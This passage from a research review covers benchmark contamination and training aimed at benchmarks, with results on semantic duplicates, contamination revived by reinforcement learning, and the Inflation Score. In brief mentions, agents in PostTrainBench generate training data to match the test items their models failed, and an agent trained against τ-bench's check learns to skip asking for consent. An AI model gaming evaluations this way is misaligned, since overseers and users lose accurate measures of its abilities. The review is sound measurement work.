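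The researchers used an embedding model to convert every training example and test item into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They then ranked the training examples by their similarity to each test item. Similar texts are often not equivalent, so for the two programming benchmarks a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether up to 100 candidates per test item from each of five datasets were equivalent to that item. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the flagged pairs.

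The researchers tested the judge on 190 examples they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs with the same task and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a harder version of the test problem, so the counts are probably too low by the researchers' own definition.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when only each problem's closest match was counted. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

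The search found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery. For ZebraLogic, it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the reinforcement-learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The preference data contained no duplicates, so they can't explain the 10.4-point rise after preference training. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the 4.5-point rise after reinforcement learning to the copies, which is plausible, although training on other problems may have contributed.

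How alarming the MBPP and CodeForces figures are depends on what counts as a duplicate. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of the pairs by type:

| Relation of the training example to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
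| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Some matches are looser than the definition suggests. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The matching training example asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same method solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is most of the difficulty, and the training example doesn't show it. Other matches pose the same problem, but a trivial one, such as calculating the volume of a sphere. The 100% figure for MBPP therefore partly reflects how ordinary its exercises are.

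Spiesberger and colleagues also reproduced the filters that developers have described in their model reports, nearly all of which compare wording, and applied them to the confirmed pairs. These are the shares that each would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared run of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
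| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The last row includes three standard methods not shown separately, two of which ran only on MBPP. The Olmo team had already filtered this data, so the remaining pairs are mostly ones that a comparison of wording would miss. The table is therefore good evidence that soft contamination remains after filtering, but it doesn't show what share of all contamination a filter catches.

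### The estimated natural rate

To make their later experiment realistic, Spiesberger and colleagues needed the share of training examples that duplicate any one test item. They took random candidates for each MBPP item from the 0.1% of training examples most similar to it, and 40% of these were semantic duplicates. Ignoring any duplicates outside that 0.1%, the rate is

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

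They call this rate conservative because it leaves out less similar duplicates and those the judge missed. It is still surprisingly high. The version of MBPP they searched for has 257 tasks, so at 4 in 10,000 for each task, about a tenth of all training examples would duplicate some MBPP task, or fewer if many examples match several tasks. That is believable only if "duplicate" is defined broadly. Excluding pairs that share only an algorithm would lower the rate to roughly 2 in 10,000.

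### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

The researchers split the test items of MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of one half (the seen items), with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark.

The semantic duplicates differed by benchmark. MuSR's makers had generated each mystery from a tree of facts about the suspects, so a new story from the same tree served as a duplicate. For ZebraLogic, language models reworded the clues or replaced the categories (colours with shapes, for instance), and a program changed the order of the clues. For MBPP, Claude wrote new Python solutions to the same tasks. The accuracy figures are in per cent:

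| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No further training (all items) | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No further training (all items) | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
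| Reworded clues | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Clues reworded and shuffled, categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No further training (all items) | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

MuSR best fits the description of shallow generalization. Accuracy rose by about 20 points with both exact and semantic duplicates, and by the same amount on the seen and unseen halves. A model that had memorised particular cases would have gained more on the seen half, so the model must have learned something about MuSR mysteries in general, possibly the teacher's way of solving them. Students of Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries, reached 86–87% in a shorter training run, while students of GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, reached only 81–83%.

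This makes it less certain that duplication caused the gain. For an unseen mystery, the training examples are other mysteries from the same generator, and newly invented ones might have worked just as well. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the non-duplicates most similar to MuSR items, and its score hardly changed (68.6% with examples from the fine-tuning data). They conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough. But Olmo 3's data contains nothing that closely resembles a MuSR mystery, so this comparison didn't test the effect of close imitations that duplicate no test item.

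The flat control scores are weak evidence too. Olmo 3 gets 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a moderate improvement in reasoning about crimes might not show in its score. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised accuracy on both halves, reworded ones had almost no effect, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that combining the alterations made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test. Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it.

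On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the items they copied. New solutions helped both halves and raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than the gain on MBPP itself, which is evidence against the generalization being shallow. The standard errors of the two HumanEval scores are just under four points each, so the rise is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), the researchers guess that the new solutions were varied enough to require some real generalization. Their prompt supports this, since it asked Claude for a different approach each time and an explanatory comment above every line of code, which could teach a model a fair amount of Python.

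All of these runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might change the size of the effects.

### Duplicates at the estimated natural rate

A training set made up of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with mostly ordinary data. They trained three base models on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. In a contaminated version of this dataset, 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR items replaced 500 ordinary examples. There were four for each of the 125 seen items, which matches the estimate of 4 in 10,000 per item. A third version had 500 exact duplicates instead. These are the accuracies on the unseen half, in per cent, after ten passes through the data:

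| Model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates of some test items raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points over training on clean data in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. In the Qwen models, exact duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by about as much. On the seen items, the Qwen models trained on exact duplicates reached 99–100%, plainly through memorisation, while those trained on semantic duplicates reached 74–78%. The Qwen models' earlier exposure to MuSR is unknown, but it would affect the clean and contaminated runs alike.

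The result for Olmo 3 is less certain than it appears in the table. After five passes, the clean and contaminated models scored about the same on the unseen items (57.4% and 56.5%). The later gap arose partly because the clean model got worse, finishing barely above the 50% expected from guessing between each mystery's two suspects. Comparing each model's better score from these two stages gives a gap of five percentage points.

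The "natural" duplication rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are common on the web, but the researchers applied it to MuSR, which has no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Because they duplicated all 125 items at once, one example in twenty was a MuSR mystery. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if these mysteries were about as common in training data as beginners' Python exercises. That is unlikely in a general collection of text, but quite possible in a synthetic dataset whose makers used a benchmark as the seed.

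### How much of the gain survives rewording

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much the benefit of a leaked question depends on its wording. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, including 100 GSM8K questions in their published form, and held out another 100 questions for comparison. They tested each model on the published wording of all 200 questions and on paraphrases it had never seen, and repeated the training with four random seeds.

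Accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 points in the published wording and 19 points in the paraphrases, relative to the questions left out. About three-quarters of the gain remained after rewording, although the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%. The comparison with left-out questions matters because rewording can change scores for reasons other than contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that rewording raised some scores and lowered others, and concludes that some apparent signs of contamination may be sensitivity to phrasing.

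Training on the leaked questions did not improve accuracy on the rest of the benchmark here. Accuracy on the left-out questions fell by nine points in the Qwen2.5 model and by 34 points in one run of OLMo-2-1B. Much of the apparent gain in that OLMo run therefore reflects a general decline that did not affect the leaked questions. Gains spread to unseen items with MuSR, but these results show that this does not always happen. It probably depends on whether the training examples teach a method the model lacks and on how much fine-tuning damages its existing abilities.

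### Contamination that fades and returns

In those experiments the duplicates arrived in the last stage of training, but test items can also enter much earlier, before post-training begins. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) followed early contamination through the later stages. The study continued the initial training of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. One version of each model received only this data, while the other also received five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens.

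They then post-trained both versions in the same way, using fine-tuning on worked solutions from the benchmarks' official training sets and reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per question and program-checked rewards. Neither method included test items, so a consistent difference between the two versions has to come from the five early copies.

The contaminated models' scores, especially on code, jumped when the models trained on the test items. Their lead over the uncontaminated models then shrank as they trained on other text, and it was close to zero by the end of the 25 billion tokens. An auditor who compared the models at that point would have concluded that the contamination no longer mattered.

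After post-training, the contaminated version led again. It was more than two points ahead in all but one reported case, and its largest lead was about four points. Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that further training had hidden the information without erasing it, and that practice on similar questions made it usable again. The copies used the same prompt format as the evaluation, which may have made them easier to recover.

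These differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at an accuracy of around 60%, the researchers' formula gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points for the gap between two models. The formula leaves out variation between training runs. Most of the gaps, taken individually, could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that they recur across models, benchmarks and training methods.

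After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on the control benchmarks, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into skills that work elsewhere.

Memory could also explain the advantage in mathematics. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers GSM8K could recognise the originals. Opoku and Banahene's paraphrase results show that this kind of carry-over happens. HumanEval is a better control because its questions are not edited versions of MBPP's, so the advantage on it is harder to explain by memory.

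Model size also seemed to matter. The researchers subtracted the contaminated model's lead on GSMPlus from its lead on GSM8K. A lead of four points on GSM8K and one on GSMPlus, for example, leaves three points that appear only on the leaked test. This difference grew with model size after fine-tuning but shrank with model size after reinforcement learning, sometimes below zero. The researchers tested only two sizes in each model family, so it's too early to extend the trend to larger models.

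### Dose, further training and answer length

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of copies of the MATH test set in the training data from zero to 3,162. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of copy count and model size. This gives tight control over contamination but takes a lot of compute, and their largest model had only 344 million parameters.

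Models trained on up to ten copies of the test set solved about as few problems as uncontaminated ones. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies. But the same number of copies makes up a larger share of a smaller model's training text, because each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and 20% for the smallest, which has 34 million parameters.

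A single copy did measurably improve the models' predictions of the text of the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the prediction loss of uncontaminated models and extended it to unlimited computing power. Nearly all the models trained on at least one copy had a lower loss than the curve's limit. This comparison depends on extending the curve far beyond the models they trained, and a lower loss did not mean more correct answers. Still, the result shows that contamination can be present in a model without showing in its benchmark score.

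These gains came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero in models trained on as many as 316 copies. Opoku and Banahene found the opposite with rewording, probably because their models could already do school arithmetic. A model that can interpret the question can match a paraphrase to an answer it has learned. The small models in the MATH experiment could solve hardly any of the problems without contamination, so they could rely only on the original text.

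More training on new text weakened the effect, consistent with the fading that Kocyigit and Yildirim observed. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set improved prediction of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than ten copies, made no difference at ten, and made prediction worse above that. The heavily contaminated models usually got better at problems with changed numbers during fine-tuning, so they were learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

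This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning revives contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones afterwards. A model can forget part of a test it memorised and still outperform one that was never trained on it. The measures also differ, since one study tracked prediction loss and the other tracked correct answers.

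Answer length matters because a model that relies on memory has to reproduce the solution one token at a time. If p_t is the chance that it produces the memorised token at position t, its chance of reproducing all T tokens is

P(T) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T = exp(−Σ L_t), with L_t = −ln p_t

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss L_t usually falls along the solution roughly as

L_t ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

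where E, A and α depend on the model and the dose. If E is clearly above zero, every token carries some risk of a mistake, and long solutions become exponentially unlikely. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance of success still approaches zero, but more slowly. If α is above 1, the model becomes more certain faster than the risks add up, and it can recite even a very long solution. Only heavily contaminated models reached that state.

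Raising the sampling temperature can undo the score gain from memorised test solutions. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most likely token, so it can recite a solution even if it gives other tokens some probability. At temperature 1 it sometimes picks one of those other tokens and departs from the memorised solution. In the largest model trained with 316 copies of the test set, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. High temperature also halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, so a fall in score doesn't by itself reveal contamination, although the researchers call high temperature a "truth serum".

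### From short answers to long agent tasks

None of these experiments trained or tested an agent. The models solved mathematics problems, logic puzzles and mysteries, or wrote short functions. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

The longer a trajectory is, the harder it is for an agent to succeed by reciting it from memory. If a model had a 99.9% chance of producing each remembered token correctly, it would recite 100 tokens without error about 90% of the time and 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. The customer's messages and the tools' results also vary between attempts, so the remembered text would soon stop fitting the situation.

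However, an agent can benefit from contamination without learning the whole trajectory. The hard part of the Ruiz task is realising that the booking has to be split. An agent that had learned this from the Ben Cole task could work out the remaining tool calls, which are routine. In software repair, the key information might be which file to edit, or a three-line fix. Contamination should therefore help more when a task depends on one short insight than when the agent has to get many separate decisions right.

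There is little direct evidence of how copied and reworded test items affect scores. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 located the relevant files on 100 matched pairs of software issues. The difference in performance within pairs was in the direction expected if contamination had raised scores, but its 95% interval included zero.

Searching for semantic duplicates is also harder with agent tasks. An MBPP item states its whole problem in a sentence or two, which an embedding can capture, but much of an airline task is in the policy, the tools and the database. Comparing only the requests can therefore match tasks that need different actions under different policies, or miss tasks that need the same action but are worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues note that their work doesn't cover synthetic data from reinforcement-learning environments,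 where agents now do much of their training.

Reinforcement learning can bring back hidden contamination. This is probably the result most relevant to agents, because a developer who finds no inflated scores in a base model can't assume that the finished agent's scores won't be inflated. But the evidence comes from one pass through short questions with known answers, and long tasks with delayed rewards may bring back more or less of what the model memorised.

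Agents can also find answers during the test, for example by searching the web. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that surveys leave this out when they define contamination as overlap between training and test data. An agent whose training data contains no duplicates of any kind can still have an inflated score if the solutions are online and its tools can reach them.

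## Training for a benchmark without copying its test items

Training on benchmark-adjacent data, which resembles a benchmark but doesn't contain its items, can raise an agent's score on that benchmark even if the agent can't find the answers online. Such data may copy the benchmark's task format, topics, difficulty or grading criteria.

This is informally called "benchmaxxing", but the word's meaning varies. In the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) describes it as an accusation users make when a model has impressive benchmark charts but disappoints them in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the word for any optimisation for a benchmark that keeps the test examples out of training, and "benchleaking" for cases where they get in. Under this broader definition, a benchmaxxed model could still be more useful than before.

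In the invented airline benchmark, Ana Ruiz's booking has to be split before she can use two vouchers. Training tasks can relate to that benchmark in different ways:

| Training task | Relation to the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ben Cole wants to use two vouchers on a booking for two people. The solution splits the booking. | Semantic duplicate of the Ruiz item, so contamination |
| A customer wants to add a suitcase. The functions, the style of the policy and the final database check imitate those of the benchmark. | Benchmark-adjacent |
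| A hotel guest wants a quieter room. The tools are different, and the guest decides whether the result is acceptable. | Independent |

In a large dataset, contamination is hard to distinguish from data that only resembles the benchmark. Tasks under a policy with 20 rules come in a limited number of kinds, as short programming exercises do, so thousands of imitations will probably include a few semantic duplicates of test items by chance.

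### How imitation raises a score

Some of the gain comes from practice with the benchmark's format. An agent that knows how to change a booking may still fail a test because it writes dates in the wrong form or ends the conversation before the final confirmation. Training on thousands of tasks in the same format can correct such mistakes, but the improvement only helps where that format is used.

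An agent can also learn shortcuts that work only on the benchmark. Suppose customers in an airline test mention a non-refundable ticket only when the correct response is to refuse their request. An agent trained on close imitations of this test may learn to refuse whenever a customer mentions such a ticket. It would then turn away a real customer whose flight the airline had cancelled. Copying the grading criteria can have a similar effect. τ-bench's automatic check passes attempts that skip the consent step, so an agent trained against a copy of that check gets no reward for asking for consent.

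Choosing between training recipes by their benchmark scores can raise the final score as well. Suppose a developer tries 20 recipes, and each produces an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of a benchmark's 100 tasks. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. This gain disappears if the developer tests the winning agent again. But a recipe may also suit this benchmark better than other benchmarks, and then its score will stay high on a second run. The agents in PostTrainBench used test results more directly, by generating training data to match items that their models had failed.

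### The Inflation Score

In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues compared training on benchmark-adjacent data with training directly on the test set. In controlled experiments with models of several sizes, they found that training on synthetic data without the test items could inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test items themselves.

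Their measure, the Inflation Score, requires a held-out set, which is a second test of the same ability. Let B be accuracy on the benchmark and H accuracy on the held-out set, with the subscript 1 for the model trained with the added data and 0 for the one trained without it. Following the definition in the paper's abstract,

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

Suppose a model trained without the added data scores 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out set, and the same model trained with it scores 80% and 63%. The Inflation Score is then (80 − 63) − (60 − 58) = 15 points. This equals the gain on the benchmark minus the gain on the held-out set, (80 − 60) − (63 − 58). Five of the 20 points gained on the benchmark carried over to the held-out set, so a high Inflation Score is compatible with a real improvement in ability.

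The Inflation Score depends heavily on the choice of held-out set. Spiesberger and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model on exact copies of half the MuSR mysteries. Its Inflation Score would be 0.6 points with the unseen half as the held-out set and 22.5 with TrueDetective, the control benchmark. The unseen half is too similar to the training data to be a good held-out set, and TrueDetective may be too hard.

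*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a way to write new questions that match an existing benchmark more closely. The researchers wrote questions in the style of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully. They compared the new questions with the originals on meaning and difficulty, and checked whether people could tell the two sets apart. If the new set failed, they revised it and checked it again. They concluded from the gap between models' scores on the two sets that developers were gaming the public benchmark. However, such a gap doesn't show whether a model trained on copied items or on imitations.

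Inflation Scores are also noisy because each combines four accuracies. With 100 tasks in each test, the 15-point score in the example has a standard error of about nine points if the four results are independent. Testing both models on the same tasks usually reduces the error somewhat. Many agent benchmarks have only about 100 tasks, so a developer would need repeated attempts at each task, and preferably more tasks, to measure inflation of this size reliably.

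### Factory-GSM and gradient similarity

Thankaraj and colleagues rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM to find out what the models with inflated scores had learned. Factory-GSM keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. In an invented example, a question about how many apples are left after someone with three bags of eight eats five could become one about how many valves work when three crates of eight contain five faulty ones. The solution to both is 3 × 8 − 5.

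The models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark instead of robust reasoning. That interpretation is reasonable if the drop is larger than for a model trained without the added data, because a new setting can make questions harder for any model. Most of the gain in Opoku and Banahene's experiment remained after paraphrasing, but a paraphrase usually keeps a question's setting and objects, such as apples, so it changes less of what a model might depend on.

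Thankaraj and colleagues also tried to identify the responsible training data by its gradients. The gradient of an example gives the direction in which a model's weights would have to move to change its loss on that example fastest. If g is the gradient for a training example and h the gradient for a test item, a small training step of size η on the first changes the loss on the second by approximately

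ΔL ≈ −η (g · h)

The more closely the two gradients align, the more the training example helps with the test item, even if the texts look nothing alike. Gradient similarity detected the specialisation better than a comparison of embeddings, though not perfectly. But ordinary arithmetic practice also lowers the loss on GSM8K, so high similarity alone can't distinguish narrow training data from data that is useful more widely.

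An audit of 46 open-weight models found patterns like those in the controlled experiments, so benchmark-adjacent data has plausibly inflated the scores of some released models. The audit doesn't establish that synthetic data was the cause, because copied test items or the selection of recipes could produce similar patterns.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats preparation for a benchmark as a problem of fair comparison, not as misconduct. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. This includes adding question-and-answer templates to the initial training data, and choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

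The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. They fitted the accuracy A of each model to

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the amount of computation in the model's initial training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is accuracy by guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with equal computation.

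They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the formula again. For MMLU, the practice data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. As a check on the method, they also took the older models alone, gave one copy of each some practice, and then gave both copies the same further practice. These are the gaps in percentage points:

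| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Practice on the task is therefore enough to produce a gap as large as the one between newer and older models, and equal practice removes both gaps. This doesn't prove that the newer models' lead came from practice, because nobody assigned their training data at random. After equal practice, accuracy still rose with computation, so the adjustment didn't remove all differences between models.

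Another experiment separates familiarity with the format from memory of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU to continuation scoring reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The questions were the same in both formats, so most of the newer models' advantage on these tests appears to come from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

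Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. With ordinary testing, the rankings from two benchmarks had an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 (Zhang, 2026). Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so a value of 0.52 means that they disagree on roughly a quarter of all pairs. Giving every model the same benchmark-specific training made the rankings more consistent.

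However, the adjustment depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model first does reinforcement learning on that example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The second stage rewards attempts that match the most common answer. In published results, fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model led their base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had this training, the lead almost disappeared. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that a strong teacher's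 outputs can teach more than familiarity with the task.

Models trained on test questions, even without answers, may simply overfit to them. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, where accuracy was nearly the same. This result answers the concern about overfitting but does not rule out earlier contamination. If the base models' initial training data included the test problems, the models might have caught up partly because reinforcement learning restored their recall of those problems, as it seems to have done in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment.

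### Broad and benchmark-aligned data

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of targeted training inside the model. They contrast coverage-expanding data, which adds variety in subjects, task types and formats, with benchmark-aligned data, which concentrates training on narrow patterns that matter for an evaluation. They call a gain on the targeted tests without a proportional gain elsewhere a "benchmark shadow".

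The researchers trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters from scratch. The baseline model trained on varied data throughout. Two others trained on narrower data for the first half of training and on the baseline's data for the second half. For one of these, the researchers kept a tenth of the first-half data and repeated it ten times. For the other, a language model rewrote the first-half data in more common words and more standard forms, for instance by converting programs in several languages into one language. A fourth model trained on the baseline's data but with a different learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the updates to the weights.

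They judged the results by statistics of the weights. One is the share of weight matrices whose spectral exponent, a summary of how the sizes of a matrix's components are distributed, falls between 2 and 6. Earlier work associates this range with well-trained models. These are the shares at the end of training:

| Training condition | Share in the range |
|---|---|
| Varied data | 78.6% |
| Repeated data, then varied data | 81.3% |
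| Rewritten data, then varied data | 77.2% |
| Varied data, different learning-rate schedule | 61.2% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that models recover from repetition but that a loss of variety has a lasting effect. The 1.4-point difference supporting the second claim is small, especially compared with the 17.4-point effect of changing the learning rate. Measurements of individual layers also show lasting differences in the model trained on rewritten data, which somewhat strengthens the claim.

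Neither narrow condition used data made to resemble a real benchmark, and the researchers describe both as simplified stand-ins. The comparison also measured model weights instead of test scores. It therefore can't show that benchmark-aligned data raises a score without improving broader ability, although the paper's abstract presents this as a finding.

For evidence from released models, Zou and colleagues compare vision-language systems. AndesVL-4B scored 96.0 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 95.3. On MathVision, which sets mathematics problems with pictures, AndesVL-4B scored 27.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 51.6. One would expect such uneven results from narrow training, but the models differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues accept that the link is only a correlation.

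### When targeted training helps users

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend targeted training by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics. Mexico City is 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the Games. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to see it as excellent preparation. The researchers likewise consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and want every model to have the same preparation.

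Training an agent for an airline benchmark also prepares it for the job if real customers ask for the same kinds of changes and the agent makes them with similar tools. If the benchmark's format exists only in the test, most of the improvement will be limited to the test.

Unfamiliarity with a test's format can also hide useful ability. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly on a clinical benchmark that involved diagnosing patients from their records, but after practice with the format, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. A hospital could adapt a model to its records before using it, so the score after practice may be a better guide to the accuracy the hospital would get.

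Training data targeted at a benchmark can still teach general skills. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects web documents for pretraining by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the highest-ranked documents are only moderately similar to those examples, so the method doesn't work mainly by finding copies. *FLAMES*, a study of synthetic mathematics data, finds that problems based on GSM8K and MATH can also improve results on harder, competition-level benchmarks. Thankaraj and colleagues, however, found inflated GSM8K scores with data that resembled the benchmark, so resemblance alone doesn't determine whether a gain will carry over to other tests. In *FLAMES*, methods that made problems more complex gave the best results on most measures, perhaps because they left less room for shortcuts.

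Coding agents provide a counterexample. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models that their developers had fine-tuned on records of agents repairing software, in the style of SWE-bench. They used new tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a method from its description, complete a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one. A general improvement in coding ability should have helped with these tasks, but the models showed little or no gain on them or on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

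The Django tasks gave the models one attempt and no tools, while the fine-tuning had taught them to work step by step with tools. The unfamiliar format may therefore have hidden some improvement. Giving the models equal practice with the Django format before the test would show how much. The result is still good evidence that a higher SWE-bench score does not prove better coding in general.

Defending targeted training means giving up that broader interpretation of the score. If one developer has prepared for a benchmark and another has not, scores of 80% and 70% may show which finished product does better on such tasks today, but not which model would do better after equal preparation. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for comparing finished products. A company that will use an agent unchanged needs the direct score, while for one that plans to fine-tune it,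 the score after equal preparation matters more.

To show that a gain reaches users, a developer could train two versions of an agent, one with the targeted data and one with the same amount of ordinary data. It should then test both on the target benchmark and on a control benchmark with a different format and different authors. Small changes to familiar tasks, as in the coding test MaxxBench, can provide a further check. The developer should choose the control tests before seeing any results, so that it can't pick the ones on which the targeted version happens to do well.

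The most direct evidence would come from assigning real users to the two versions at random, without telling them which one they have. An airline could record how many customers contact it again about the same problem, and how many of the agent's changes its staff reverse. For coding agents, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that passing a benchmark's tests can't replace evidence about maintainability or developers' effort. A software company could therefore measure how long its developers spend reviewing and correcting the agent's code.

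Such a trial needs about 1,470 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. Chopra and colleagues' trial of simulated-user training had 239 conversations in total. An airline with thousands of enquiries a day could run a large enough trial quickly, but most research groups could not. If the targeted version gained 20 points on the benchmark and two with customers, the training would still have been useful, but the airline should base its plans on the two-point gain.

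## What audits of coding and terminal agents show

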